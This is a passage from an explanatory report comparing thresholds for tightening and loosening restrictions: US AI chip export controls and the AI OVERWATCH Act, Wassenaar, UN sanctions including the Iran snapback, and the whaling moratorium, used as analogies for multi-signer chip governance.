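The signers could approve an emergency plan in advance for flaws that a patch can still fix. Four signatures and laboratory tests might allow a staged release, first to 1% of chips for a few hours and then to the rest. But the other 99% would remain vulnerable during those hours, when attackers could already be studying the repair.

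## Loosening and tightening US export controls on AI chips

The United States already uses export controls to limit who may have AI chips, and Congress is close to making those controls harder to loosen than to tighten. Officials and legislators change the controls through licences and votes instead of signatures. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the Commerce Department, writes the rules and issues the licences. If an export requires a licence, it is prohibited unless BIS grants one.

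### Changes that need no vote in Congress

The executive branch can currently tighten or loosen the rules by itself. Most US agencies must publish a proposed rule and take comments before it takes effect, but the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempts the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) from that requirement and from ordinary court review. Compared with the nine-signer scheme, this arrangement has one signer and a threshold of one for both tightening and loosening.

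The older controls depended mainly on where a chip was, so a Chinese company that couldn't import an advanced chip could rent time on one in Malaysia. BIS closed this gap in its latest tightening with an interim final rule, which takes effect before the agency collects comments. The law firm Morrison Foerster describes the terms in a client guide, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). A supplier anywhere in the world now needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre if it knows that the centre will provide a large amount of computing to companies with headquarters in China, Macau or another place under a US arms embargo. The same applies if only the parent company is based there.

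The rule sets the limit at 12 million units of total processing performance. A chip's score is the number of operations it performs per second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. NVIDIA's H200 scores about 15,800, so a data centre reaches the limit with roughly 760 of them. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, except when the buyer is headquartered in the US.

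BIS released the rule on 15 November 2026, and it took effect four days later. The comment period runs until 19 January. Data centres that already served such customers have 90 days, until mid-February, to obtain a licence. The rule can also apply to chips sold long ago if they are later transferred or repurposed to serve these customers.

The agency that issues a rule may not be the one that decided on it. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the Treasury and the National Security Council directed the work on the rule and wrote its text. On a jointly governed chip, one ministry could likewise sign for its state on another ministry's orders.

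The November rule was also a mixed update, because it repealed most of an earlier restriction. That restriction, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), was an interim final rule from the last days of the Biden administration. It revised the controls on chips and added one on the weights of certain AI models (the numbers a model learns in training). In May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the framework. The formal repeal came eighteen months later, so the announcement alone had loosened the controls in practice.

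The executive loosened the controls on sales to China just as easily. In December 2025 President Trump said that NVIDIA could sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers if the United States received 25% of the proceeds, according to ABC News' *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026). In January the Bureau of Industry and Security issued a final rule, *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), which changed how officials review licence applications for the H200, AMD's MI325X and similar chips. Their default had been to refuse, but they now consider each application on its merits, subject to conditions on security and supply.

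Because one signature is enough to either tighten or loosen the controls, they can switch back and forth repeatedly, as exporters have often seen since 2025. Loosening is harder to reverse than tightening, because BIS can lift a ban within days but can't retrieve H200s that are already in Chinese data centres.

### The AI OVERWATCH Act

Ten days after Trump's H200 announcement, Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, introduced a bill to give Congress a role in such decisions. The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI OVERWATCH Act* (2025) would let BIS tighten controls on its own but require it to go through several steps to loosen them.

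The bill would end every existing licence to sell covered chips to a "country of concern" on the day it became law. Those countries are China, Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Russia and Venezuela under Nicolás Maduro. BIS would then have to refuse all new licences until 14 days after the administration sent Congress a national security strategy on chip exports. After that, BIS could approve a sale only after sending the application to one committee in each house of Congress and waiting at least 30 days. If Congress enacted a joint resolution against the sale within those 30 days, BIS could not issue the licence. BIS also could not use a general licence to approve many sales at once.

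For each application, BIS would have to certify that enforceable safeguards keep the buyer from supporting a country of concern's military, intelligence, surveillance or hacking capabilities. It would also have to certify that the sale wouldn't leave American buyers short of chips or reduce the US lead in installed computing power. These duties could restrain an honest official more than the threat of a vote would. But the agency that wants to approve the sale would also make the certification, and because the bill would become part of the 2018 act, a competitor or advocacy group would find it hard to challenge a doubtful certification in court.

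The temporary ban has a similar weakness. The House text sets no deadline for the strategy, so the administration decides how long the ban lasts. A president who favours sales could have a strategy ready and end the ban about two weeks after the bill passes, while one who opposes them could keep the ban in place indefinitely by never sending the strategy.

Republican senator Jim Banks introduced a companion bill in April 2026 with Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, and four others. The U.S. Senate's *AI OVERWATCH Act* (2026) keeps the notice, the certifications and the temporary ban but drops the clause on joint resolutions. Congress would receive the application at least 30 days before approval, or 60 if it arrived between 10 July and 7 September, when members are often away. Congress would have to pass an ordinary law to stop the sale, with no special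 procedure to bring the matter to a vote.

The Senate bill is much stricter about the best chips. It creates a second class, "restricted" chips, for which BIS must indefinitely refuse all licences. The class starts at a processing performance of 21,000, the same threshold as in the January rule. The H200 is below it, and NVIDIA's Blackwell B200, at about 36,000, is well above it. For chips first sold after 1 January 2026, the threshold is 4,800, so NVIDIA couldn't avoid the ban by designing a new model that scored 20,900.

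### Who may change the numbers

Narrowing the definition of a covered chip weakens a limit on chips. Both bills write the technical parameters into law, including total processing performance, performance relative to the chip's area, and how fast the chip exchanges data with its memory. The memory parameter covers NVIDIA's H20, which the company designed to stay under the earlier limits on processing.

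Under the House text, BIS could change these parameters starting 18 months after the strategy reaches Congress, if the Operating Committee for Export Policy approves by majority vote. The Commerce, State, Defense and Energy departments each have one vote on this committee, so a change would need three votes and any two departments could block it. The same majority is required to control more chips or to release some. All four departments answer to the president, so they are much less independent than four states would be.

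The Senate text makes BIS wait 24 months before making a change. The change must not harm national security, and at least 30 days beforehand the administration must consult the two committees in Congress and send them an updated strategy. The same procedure applies to changing the definition of a restricted chip. After two years, the administration could raise the threshold from 21,000 to 40,000 and make the B200 eligible for a licence without a vote in Congress. The ban has no expiry date, but three departments could use such changes to make it ineffective.

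During the waiting period, the definition of a covered chip is easier to widen than to narrow. A chip is covered if it meets the bill's own numerical thresholds or if BIS has classified it under certain entries in its control list. BIS can bring more chips under the bill at any time by extending those entries, but if it narrows them, chips that meet the thresholds are still covered.

Both bills also fix the formula for processing performance as it stood on 15 December 2025 (House) or 1 January 2026 (Senate), so BIS cannot loosen the limit by counting operations differently. But unless someone updates it, a fixed limit of 4,800 will become stricter as chips get faster, because it will cover more and more ordinary data-centre products. A cap on the size of training runs becomes looser as algorithms improve, because the same amount of computation can train a more capable model.

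### From two bills to the defence package

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved an amended version of Mast's bill, the AI OVERWATCH Act, by a wide margin in January. In July, Banks got the act into the Senate's version of the annual defence bill, according to WBIW's *Sen. Banks secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026). It was one of three chip export measures added to the bill that month, according to Chow's *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (2026). The others were the Chip Security Act, on tracking chips, and the MATCH Act, on chipmaking machines.

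Tim Scott, the Republican chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, first backed the three measures on 3 December, according to the Politico report quoted in Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). His was the last approval the negotiators needed, and they expected to release the full package within days, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026), which draws on Bloomberg's reporting. Both houses still have to pass it.

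| | House bill, December 2025 | Senate bill, April 2026 | Defence bill, as reported on 4 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time for Congress to review a licence | 30 days | 30 days, or 60 in summer | 30 days |
| Power to block it | joint resolution | ordinary law only | Congress can block within the 30 days |
| Chips of Blackwell's class | treated like other covered chips | no licences, with no end date | no sales for at least 18 months |

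The versions differ most in who can end the ban on stronger chips. Under the House bill, the administration can end it by filing a report. Under the Senate bill, it stays in place until Congress repeals it or the administration changes the definition of the chips it covers. An 18-month ban, by contrast, expires without a decision from anyone. This prevents an administration from lifting the ban hastily, and it keeps a mistaken ban from lasting only because nobody can agree to lift it.

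The defence package also includes language on remote access, so Congress may soon put into law some of the limits BIS imposed by itself in November. A later administration could not then repeal those limits by issuing a rule.

Attaching the measures to the defence bill makes them harder to stop. Congress has passed such a bill every year for more than half a century, and a president who objected only to the chip provisions would have to veto the whole bill. When Trump vetoed the defence bill in December 2020 for other reasons, the House overrode him by 322 votes to 87 and the Senate by 81 to 13. Bundling can also work against a restriction. Faisal reports that in 2025 NVIDIA lobbied, with White House support, to remove a similar measure, the GAIN AI Act, from that year's defence bill.

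### How much a disapproval resolution can stop

The president can veto a joint resolution blocking a sale, and probably will if the administration has just approved that sale. Overriding the veto takes two-thirds of the votes in each house, which is 67 senators and 290 representatives if every member votes. The veto therefore stands if 34 senators or 146 representatives support it, and the president's own party nearly always has more seats than that.

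Those numbers would be the same without the AI OVERWATCH Act, since Congress can already pass a law against any sale and override a veto. The House text adds information, a delay and an easier path to a vote. In the Senate, it uses the procedure for arms sales, under which supporters can force a resolution out of committee after ten days and opponents can't filibuster it. In the House, the resolution gets priority only after a committee has reported it, so a committee majority that favours the sale can deny it priority by not reporting it.

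The 30-day limit also leaves Congress little time. The resolution must become law before day 30 to bind BIS under this clause. A president has ten days, not counting Sundays, to sign or veto it, which can mean up to twelve calendar days. To leave any time for an override, both houses would have to pass it by about day 17, a week after the Senate could first force it out of committee.

Arms sales have long shown how this works. In the 1970s Congress gave itself the power to block a major sale by a majority vote in both houses, with no role for the president. In 1981 the House voted 301 to 111 against selling AWACS surveillance aircraft to Saudi Arabia, but the Senate voted 52 to 48 to let the sale proceed. Two years later the Supreme Court ruled in *INS v. Chadha* that Congress can't overturn executive decisions by votes that bypass the president. Congress then changed the arms-sale law to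 require a joint resolution, which the president can veto.

In 1986 both houses passed a resolution against a sale of missiles to Saudi Arabia. President Reagan vetoed it and took the most controversial item, the Stinger missile, out of the package. The Senate then voted 66 to 34 for an override, one vote short of the two-thirds needed. In 2019 Congress passed three resolutions against sales to Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, and President Trump vetoed all of them. No override attempt won more than 46 votes in the Senate. As of the end of 2025, Congress had never blocked an arms sale with a joint resolution.

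The votes of 1986 and 2019 would have stopped the sales under the rule that applied before 1983, but they failed because the threshold had risen from a half to two-thirds. Still, the loss of the Stingers suggests that the prospect of defeat in Congress can change what a president tries to sell, even if Congress fails to block the sale. Administrations have also delayed or altered arms sales after private objections from senior members of the committees that review them, but that custom depends on goodwill. In 2019 the Trump administration skipped the review period by declaring an emergency, as the arms-sale law permits. Mast's bill as introduced has no emergency exception.

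### Requiring Congress to approve

Some legislators have proposed reversing the rule for arms sales, so that a sale could go ahead only if Congress voted for it. Joe Biden suggested this as a senator in 1986. In 2021, Senators Chris Murphy, Mike Lee and Bernie Sanders included it in their National Security Powers Act for sales of several kinds of weapons above set values. Neither proposal became law.

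The table shows what each rule would mean for a chip sale that the president supports. It assumes that every member votes, and it leaves out the vice president's tie-breaking vote in the Senate.

| Rule | Enough to let the sale proceed | Enough to stop it | If Congress doesn't vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Congress may disapprove | 34 senators or 146 representatives | 67 senators and 290 representatives | the sale proceeds |
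| Congress must approve | 51 senators and 218 representatives | 50 senators or 218 representatives | the sale stops |

An approval rule would restrain chip sales, and it could easily stop them altogether. Whoever sets the timetable in either house could block a sale by never scheduling a vote, much as a signer can stop a chip update by not replying. Congress would also struggle to vote on every licence that a large exporter needs. It could instead approve a category of sales in advance, as the FDA does with planned changes to medical devices, but it would then have to trust the administration to decide which sales belong in the category.

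US law on nuclear exports uses both rules. An agreement to share civilian nuclear technology normally takes effect unless Congress enacts a resolution against it. If the agreement lacks one of the standard safeguards against the spread of weapons, Congress has to approve it. India has nuclear weapons and doesn't accept inspection of all its nuclear sites, so its 2008 agreement needed approval. The House approved it by 298 votes to 117 and the Senate by 86 to 13. So requiring approval doesn't always block a deal, at least when the president makes it a priority. Using both rules also avoids votes on routine agreements. A similar law for chips might let Congress disapprove sales of the H200 but require its approval for anything more powerful. The Senate's ban on restricted chips comes close to this, apart from the power to redefine which chips are restricted.

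### Supporters and industry

FDD Action's *H.R. 6875, the AI OVERWATCH Act* (2026), an endorsement from a Washington advocacy group, argues that the American lead in advanced chips is critical to national security and that Congress should oversee sales that could erode it. Many supporters also distrust the people who now decide on these sales. At a Senate hearing on 3 December, Warren accused NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, of raising profits at the expense of national security, and said the main questions included why the government had let him (Hendrix, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*, 2026). The 25% payment lends some support to this distrust, because the government judges whether an H200 sale is safe and also earns money from it.

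Scott told the same hearing that the door to China must be locked and "the key must be thrown away", but the act he had just endorsed lets sales of weaker chips continue after notice to Congress.

Chip companies have fought the restrictions for much of the year. NVIDIA and AMD lobbied the White House to remove or soften the China provisions, according to Mills (2026) in *China Chip Export Controls Targeted by Nvidia and AMD*. Todd Tiahrt, a former Republican congressman, argued in *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026) that leaving chip rules out of the defence bill would protect American technology without harming the industry. The industry argues more broadly that Chinese companies that can't buy American chips will buy Chinese ones. That would help China's chipmakers grow and deprive American firms of money for research.

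Much therefore depends on whether access to American chips would slow China's efforts to make its own. Both bills order the administration to examine this in its strategy, along with how capable Chinese AI would be if it relied only on Chinese chips. But they impose the ban before anyone has the answer. This makes sense if selling too many chips would do more lasting harm than selling too few. The industry replies that selling too few could also do lasting harm, because lost customers may not come back. Chinese regulators have already discouraged companies from buying the H20, so American chipmakers may lose some of those customers whatever Congress does.

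NVIDIA's position has become less clear. At the hearing, Banks accused the company of spending $5 million to fight his earlier bill and now claiming to support such limits. NVIDIA has less to lose from them now that it has stopped selling the H200 in China. According to Faisal, it has told investors to expect no revenue from the country, although sales of less advanced chips there brought in $2.4 billion last quarter.

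Signing thresholds for export licences do not affect chips that are smuggled without a licence. *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (Mollman, 2026) reports that Huang told the senators he believed smugglers were taking computers with NVIDIA chips into China. The Chip Security Act is meant to address smuggling through location tracking or inventory checks. Days before the hearing, NVIDIA said it would require specialised AI cloud companies outside the United States to use its tracking software, which can support audits by the US government.

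### Consensus in the Wassenaar Arrangement

National controls are weaker when a buyer can get the same goods from another country, so exporting states try to keep common lists. Their main forum is the Wassenaar Arrangement, founded in 1996, whose 42 members agree on which weapons and "dual-use" goods (civilian products with military uses) they should control. The members include Russia but not China. Adding or removing an item takes every member's consent, so the thresholds for tightening and loosening are both 42 of 42.

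This rule became a serious obstacle after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022. Western officials complained that Russia was blocking new entries that most other members wanted, including some for quantum computers and advanced chipmaking. Russia had an obvious interest in blocking them because many of the controls targeted it.

The members could act anyway, because the lists aren't binding and each state can control more items under its own export law. In 2023 Japan began requiring licences for 23 kinds of chipmaking equipment, and the Netherlands did the same for some machines made by ASML, the leading producer of equipment for printing circuits on chips. Britain, France, Spain and Canada adopted national controls on quantum computers and other new technologies. In September 2024 BIS published similar controls and waived its licence requirement for many exports to countries that had adopted equivalent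 controls. The prospect of easier trade with the United States gave states a reason to act without waiting for Russia. In 2025 the European Union added to its own list items that Wassenaar had failed to adopt.

So the veto delayed a common rule but didn't prevent the restrictions. States restricted different items from different dates, which let exporters and buyers look for gaps. Jointly signed chips might not allow even these separate restrictions, because under unanimity eight of nine signers can't adopt a new rule without the ninth. A design could let each state add stricter rules to the chips on its own territory, but that would leave the ninth state's chips unrestricted. Export controls reach further because a few countries make goods that everyone else needs.

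Loosening is also a national decision under Wassenaar. A member may license the export of a listed item even if the other 41 object. Wassenaar's Cold War predecessor, CoCom, was much stricter. Its members, the United States and its allies, kept a list of goods to withhold from the Soviet bloc. All of them had to agree to an exception for a sensitive item, so one government could block a sale by another country's company. After the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, the United States used this power to refuse general exceptions for the Soviet Union, a policy it ended in 1989 after Soviet troops had left. European governments had long resented the American veto, and the members did not carry it over to Wassenaar after they dissolved CoCom in 1994.

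The United States now relies more on its power over supply chains than on a vote among allies. The MATCH Act, the third measure in the defence package, would restrict sales and servicing of chipmaking machines from ASML and Japan's Tokyo Electron, and would give partner governments 150 days to align their own controls. Faisal reports that negotiators softened the servicing provision, so that ASML would need American permission to maintain restricted machines in China instead of facing a complete ban.

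## UN sanctions and the veto over lifting them

Unlike Wassenaar's lists, UN Security Council sanctions bind every UN member. The Council has fifteen members, five of them permanent (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States). A substantive decision needs nine votes in favour and no vote against from a permanent member. An abstention isn't a veto, and no member can veto a procedural decision, such as whether to hold a meeting.

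A permanent member of the UN Security Council can veto a resolution to lift sanctions as well as one to impose them. If sanctions have no end date, a single permanent member can therefore keep them in force against the wishes of the other fourteen members. In 1993 the legal scholar David Caron called this power the "reverse veto".

Even without vetoes, the Security Council's requirement of nine votes out of 15 would preserve the status quo when seven or eight members support sanctions, because that is too few to impose them but enough to prevent the others from lifting them. With vetoes, a single permanent member can keep sanctions in place.

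### Iraq in the 1990s

Four days after Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990, the Security Council banned nearly all trade with Iraq by 13 votes to 0, with Cuba and Yemen abstaining. The embargo had no end date. After the war, the Council promised to lift the ban on Iraqi exports once its members agreed that Iraq had given up its weapons of mass destruction and long-range missiles. The Council also reviewed the sanctions regularly, but they stayed the same unless the members agreed to change them.

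The permanent members soon disagreed about the embargo's purpose. In 1997 the US secretary of state, Madeleine Albright, rejected the view that sanctions should end if Iraq met its weapons obligations. France and Russia wanted to ease sanctions as Iraq made progress, but the United States or Britain could veto any resolution to do so. The main embargo lasted almost thirteen years, ending only after a US-led invasion had removed the Iraqi government.

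The Council softened the embargo from 1996 by letting Iraq sell oil to pay for food and medicine, but the committee that supervised the sanctions worked by consensus, so any member could put a contract on hold. By 2002 holds covered more than $5 billion of goods. That year the Council reversed the default, so that civilian contracts went ahead unless they included items on a list of goods with possible military uses. No member had to give up its veto, because the Council changed what happened when the committee failed to agree.

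Caron feared that the reverse veto would also make Council members hesitate to start a measure that one state could prevent them from ending. He suggested that the resolution creating a measure include a different voting rule for ending it. Chip signers might hesitate for the same reason. If unlocking takes all nine signatures, a signer with moderate evidence of danger may refuse a restriction that it would accept for three months.

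### Sanctions that end unless the Council renews them

In 2000 the Council began setting end dates for sanctions. One of the first applied to a twelve-month arms embargo on Ethiopia and Eritrea. The Council let the embargo lapse in 2001, after the two countries had made peace, without needing a vote to lift it. In 2023 the Council also added an end date to its older sanctions on Sudan. It renewed them unanimously for another year in September 2025, according to the *October 2025 Monthly Forecast* from Security Council Report, an organisation that follows the Council's work.

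When sanctions expire unless the Security Council renews them, the veto helps permanent members that want to end them rather than those that want to keep them. The Council voted unanimously in 2017 to create sanctions against people who obstructed a peace agreement in Mali. By 2023 Mali's military rulers had brought in the Russian mercenary group Wagner and wanted the sanctions lifted. In August that year thirteen members voted to renew them, China abstained and Russia vetoed the renewal. The sanctions ended the next day. Russia had proposed renewing them for one final year if the experts monitoring them stopped work immediately, but no other member voted for that.

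By setting end dates, the Council gave up sanctions that could outlast a change of alliances. Under the old practice, Mali would have needed all five permanent members to accept an end to the sanctions, but with an end date it needed only one of them to veto renewal. Renewal dates also give each permanent member a regular chance to demand weaker terms.

Monitoring can expire separately from the sanctions it supports. The UN sanctions on North Korea have no end date, but the panel of experts that investigated violations had to be renewed every year. Russia vetoed the renewal in March 2024, which ended UN monitoring, according to Associated Press' *Russia and China veto US proposal for UN experts to keep monitoring* (2026). Thirteen Security Council members had voted to keep the panel, which had been investigating North Korean arms shipments to Russia. The sanctions remain in force, but a group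 of eleven states now does the monitoring outside the UN.

A chip regime would have the same weakness if its restrictions were permanent but the mandate of its inspectors or testing laboratory needed regular renewal. A state could refuse to renew the body that would catch it cheating, even if it couldn't unlock the chips. The inspectors' mandate should therefore last at least as long as the restriction they check.

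### The Iran snapback

In 2015 Iran agreed with six powers and the European Union to limit its nuclear programme in return for relief from sanctions. Western governments wanted to be able to restore the sanctions if Iran broke the deal, but Russia or China could veto an ordinary resolution to do so. Resolution 2231, which endorsed the deal, avoided this by reversing the question. Sievers and Daws (2015), in *Will the Iran Plan of Action "snapback" provision have a wider impact*, quote the procedure, which had four steps:

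1. A state taking part in the deal notifies the Council of what it believes is "significant non-performance" of the commitments.
2. Any Council member may submit a draft resolution to keep the sanctions lifted. If nobody does so within 10 days, the Council's president must.
3. The Council votes on the draft within 30 days of the notification.
4. If the Council has not adopted it when the 30 days are over, the sanctions in six earlier resolutions apply again.

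A Russian veto of the draft would only have helped to bring the sanctions back. Any permanent member that wanted them back could veto the draft, so France, for example, could both make the complaint and ensure that it succeeded. Delay didn't help Iran's supporters either, because if the president never held the vote, the Council would not have adopted the draft and the sanctions would return.

The Council used the same nine votes and the same vetoes for Iraq, Mali and Iran, with three different results.

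| Sanctions | Question before the Council | Effect of one veto |
|---|---|---|
| Iraq, with no end date | Should they end? | they continue |
| Mali, with a yearly end date | Should they continue? | they end |
| Iran, after a complaint | Should they stay lifted? | they return |

John Bolton, a former US ambassador to the UN, objected in 2015 that the snapback in Resolution 2231 set a precedent for getting around the veto, including the American one. Sievers and Daws reply that any of the five permanent members could have vetoed the resolution, so the snapback existed only because all five accepted it. The chips' signers would likewise need to agree to a snapback at the start, because it changes how many of them it takes to restrict the chips.

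Requiring agreement to keep a sanction, rather than to lift it, can also make loosening easier. Since 2011, when an independent Ombudsperson recommends removing a name from the Security Council's al-Qaida sanctions list, the name comes off after 60 days unless all fifteen members of the sanctions committee agree to keep it or one of them refers the case to the full Council. Before 2011, a single member could keep a name on the list indefinitely. Sievers and Daws note that a few other committees have sometimes used this "negative consensus", in which a decision passes unless everyone rejects it.

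### Who could start the clock

The United States was the first to try to use the snapback, in August 2020, two years after leaving the deal. In a letter circulated by the United Nations (2020), it argued that Resolution 2231 gave "the United States" a fixed right to start the process and that leaving a non-binding political arrangement couldn't remove that right. Thirteen of the fifteen Council members disagreed. No Council president submitted the required draft, and when the United States announced that the sanctions had returned, almost every other government ignored it. The next US administration withdrew the claim.

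Britain, France and Germany, known as the E3, had a stronger position because they had stayed in the deal. On 12 August 2025 they told the Council that the conditions for a snapback existed, and on 28 August they made the formal complaint (United Nations, 2025). France said that Iran had exceeded every limit in the deal and restricted inspections. Russia called the E3 themselves "chronic violators" of the deal, and China blamed the American withdrawal for Iran's reduced compliance. These accusations did not affect the procedure. Britain's representative argued that it required only a participant's notification (United Nations, *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution that Would Continue Iran Sanctions Relief*).

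Unless Resolution 2231 was extended, the E3 would also lose the power to trigger snapback when the resolution expired on 18 October 2025. They had offered an extension if Iran resumed cooperation with inspectors, addressed concerns about its enriched uranium and returned to serious negotiations. If a power to impose restrictions is about to expire, its holders may use it before the deadline even when waiting would be wiser.

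### The votes of September 2025

South Korea, which held the Council's presidency, submitted a draft resolution to keep the sanctions on Iran lifted on 8 September but delayed the vote while talks continued, according to Security Council Report (2025). On 19 September, four members voted for the draft (Algeria, China, Pakistan and Russia), nine voted against, and Guyana and South Korea abstained. Amiri (2025), in *UN Security Council votes against lifting Iran 'snapback' sanctions*, reported that the draft fell short of the nine votes it needed, so it would have failed even if no member had a veto.

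The outcome still depended on which question the Council voted on. If it had voted on whether to restore the sanctions, and every member had held the same view, the proposal would have received exactly the nine votes it needed. But Russia and China would have vetoed it, and Iran would have kept its sanctions relief.

A week later Russia and China proposed a six-month extension of Resolution 2231, to 18 April 2026. It failed by the same 4 to 9 vote, with the same two abstentions, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution Extending Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action*. Slovenia objected that the extension set no precise conditions for Iran to meet. Reuters' *Russian and Chinese push to delay return of Iran sanctions fails* (2025) reported that the sanctions were due to return at 8 p.m. New York time on 27 September. They freeze Iranian assets abroad, ban arms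 deals and penalise work on ballistic missiles.

The restored sanctions have no end date, so the reverse veto applies to them too. The US representative told the Council that their return didn't rule out "later removal through diplomacy". But removal now takes a new resolution, which the United States, Britain or France could veto alone.

### Sanctions in force but in dispute

Russia's representative said on 26 September that there had been no snapback and would be none. According to Security Council Report's *June 2026 Monthly Forecast* (2026), Russia, China and Iran hold that Resolution 2231 expired on 18 October 2025 and that the Council has finished considering the Iranian nuclear issue. The E3 and their supporters maintain that the old sanctions are back in force, along with the committee that supervises them and its panel of experts. UN staff sided with the E3 and put the sanctions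 list back online.

Russia and China couldn't veto the return of the sanctions, but they could obstruct the bodies meant to enforce them. The Council appoints experts by consensus, so the restored panel never had any members, according to *Russia, China end mandate for independent monitoring of UN sanctions on Iran* (Nichols, 2026). Because of the same dispute, the Council still hadn't agreed in August 2026 on who would lead its committees that year, a record deadlock according to *Iran sanctions dispute paralyses UN Security Council in record eight-month deadlock* (Massoud, 2026).

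Russia and China tried to block a June meeting on the sanctions but lost the vote 11 to 2, and they could not use their vetoes because the question was procedural. At the meeting, Liberia proposed that UN staff report on Iran while the dispute lasted (United Nations' *Security Council Warned Iran Nuclear Stalemate Is Creating Oversight Vacuum*). That would have restored some reporting without a panel, but the Council would have had to request it.

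On 17 September 2026 the United States asked the Council to extend the panel's mandate for a year. Eleven members voted in favour, Pakistan and Somalia abstained, and Russia and China vetoed the extension. The mandate was due to expire nine days later, according to Anadolu's *Russia, China veto UN Security Council Iran sanctions panel in contentious session*. The committee itself has no fixed term, as The Citizen's *UN faces contentious Iran nuclear vote ahead of General Assembly* reports, so it needs no renewal that its opponents could veto. The United States said it would now focus on getting the committee a chair and updating the sanctions list. By 1 October it was also pressing for a new multilateral monitoring body, according to Massoud's (2026) *US pushes for new UN multilateral body to monitor Iran sanctions*.

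### A snapback for chips

Signers could attach a snapback to an unlock. Suppose six of nine signers approve an unlock on the condition that, if any signer later complains, the restriction returns after 30 days unless six sign to keep the chips open. Four signers could then restore the restriction by refusing to sign. The snapback would not lower the number of signers needed, because four could already impose the restriction under thresholds of 4 to restrict and 6 to unlock.

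With those thresholds, reversing the question changes only the effect of silence, which then counts towards a restriction, as it does when chips stop by default. How the question is framed matters much more under unanimity. If every decision needs all nine signatures, then by refusing to sign, one signer can keep an open-ended restriction forever, end one that needs renewal, or bring one back through a snapback.

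With a threshold of six, three hostile signers could exploit the fact that the chips lock if too few signers respond. If they refused to sign, all six honest signers would have to sign within 30 days to keep the chips open. Even if each had a 98% chance of doing so, the chips would lock by accident after about one complaint in nine. Hostile signers who complained every month would have a 77% chance of locking the chips at least once within a year. The rules would have to limit repeated complaints, as ZKsync limits repeated freezes, and give the restored restriction an end date so that it didn't create a new reverse veto.

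The 30-day notice is also riskier for chips. Iran kept its sanctions relief during that month, and a laboratory could use the time to finish training a dangerous model. Locking the chips as soon as a signer complains would prevent this, but any one signer could then stop them for a month.

### When states can refuse to comply

Sanctions work only as far as governments carry them out. Russia and China can declare the snapback void and keep trading with Iran, regardless of what the Council's rules imply. Signed updates act on the chips directly. If a chip needs a current ruleset to keep running, it applies the rules that carry enough valid signatures, even if a government considers them illegal. To avoid those rules, the government would have to break the chip's protections or obtain other hardware, which takes much longer than declaring a sanction void. This advantage is smaller if owners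 install updates voluntarily, because they can then ignore a restriction much as a state can ignore a sanction.

When chips enforce restrictions directly, governments also lose the ability to block misuse by refusing to comply. In 2020 other governments judged that the United States had no right to start the snapback, and the sanctions stayed lifted. A chip would have checked only whether the complaint carried a valid American signature. Unless the signers had already removed the American key, the 30-day countdown would have begun, and keeping the chips unrestricted would have required a vote that the Council never held. A chip regime would therefore have to settle in advance when a state that leaves the agreement loses its key, and who can remove that key.

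## The whaling moratorium and its three-quarters rule

In the International Whaling Commission (IWC), any group with more than a quarter of the votes can keep a restriction in force, though no single government has a veto. In 1982 the Commission adopted a moratorium on commercial whaling and promised to review it by 1990. The moratorium has lasted forty years because its opponents have never won the three-quarters majority needed to lift it.

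### One threshold for both directions

The Commission lists its catch limits, seasons and protected areas in a document called the Schedule. The founding treaty, reproduced in the Centre for International Law's *1946 International Convention for the Regulation of Whaling* (1946), gives each member one vote and requires three-quarters of the votes cast to change the Schedule. Most other decisions require a simple majority.

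The moratorium passed by 25 votes to 7, with 5 abstentions. It needed three-quarters of the 32 votes cast, or 24, so it had one to spare. On a chip, an abstention would have the same effect as a refusal. If the Commission had counted abstentions that way, the moratorium would have needed 28 votes from the 37 governments taking part and would have failed.

The moratorium in the International Whaling Commission's *International Convention for the Regulation of Whaling, 1946, Schedule* (2018) sets commercial catch limits at zero from the 1985/86 season onwards. The Commission was to assess the effects by 1990 and "consider modification", but it did not promise to end the ban, so the limit stayed at zero unless members agreed on another. Review dates can also lapse. The Commission was due to review its Indian Ocean Sanctuary, an area closed to commercial whaling, in 2002. It kept the ban that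 year and never discussed whether to set another review date.

With nine signers, a three-quarters rule requires seven signatures to either tighten or loosen restrictions, so the status quo holds when three to six signers support a restriction. Equal thresholds can therefore act as a ratchet: if seven signers imposed a restriction and four of them later changed their minds, the remaining three could keep it in place.

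| Vote | For | Against | Needed to change the Schedule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1982: adopt the moratorium | 25 | 7 | 24 |
| 2006: call the moratorium no longer necessary | 33 | 32 | 49 |
| 2018: Japan's reform package | 27 | 41 | 51 |
| 2018: create a South Atlantic sanctuary | 39 | 25 | 48 |

The 2006 vote, reported in *Another close call whaling moratorium*, was on a resolution, which needs only a simple majority but can't change the Schedule. By 2018 the majority had moved the other way, and the Commission resolved, 40 to 27, that commercial whaling was no longer necessary. Neither vote changed the ban. At the October 2026 meeting in Hobart, supporters of whaling proposed a resolution that would have opened a path back to commercial hunting, but Grenada withdrew it on the last day (Kessler 2026, *International Whaling Commission rejects push to revive commercial whaling*).

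The three-quarters rule also blocks new restrictions. A proposed South Atlantic sanctuary would keep that region closed to whaling even if the moratorium ended. The proposal failed by one vote in 2024 (Kämmerer 2026, *Blog zur IWC-Tagung 2026*) and by four votes in 2026. Some of its supporters, including Finland and Luxembourg, were absent from the 2026 meeting, according to Astro Awani's *Cadangan wujudkan santuari paus Atlantik Selatan sekali lagi terhalang*.

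### Why the Commission gave up on quotas

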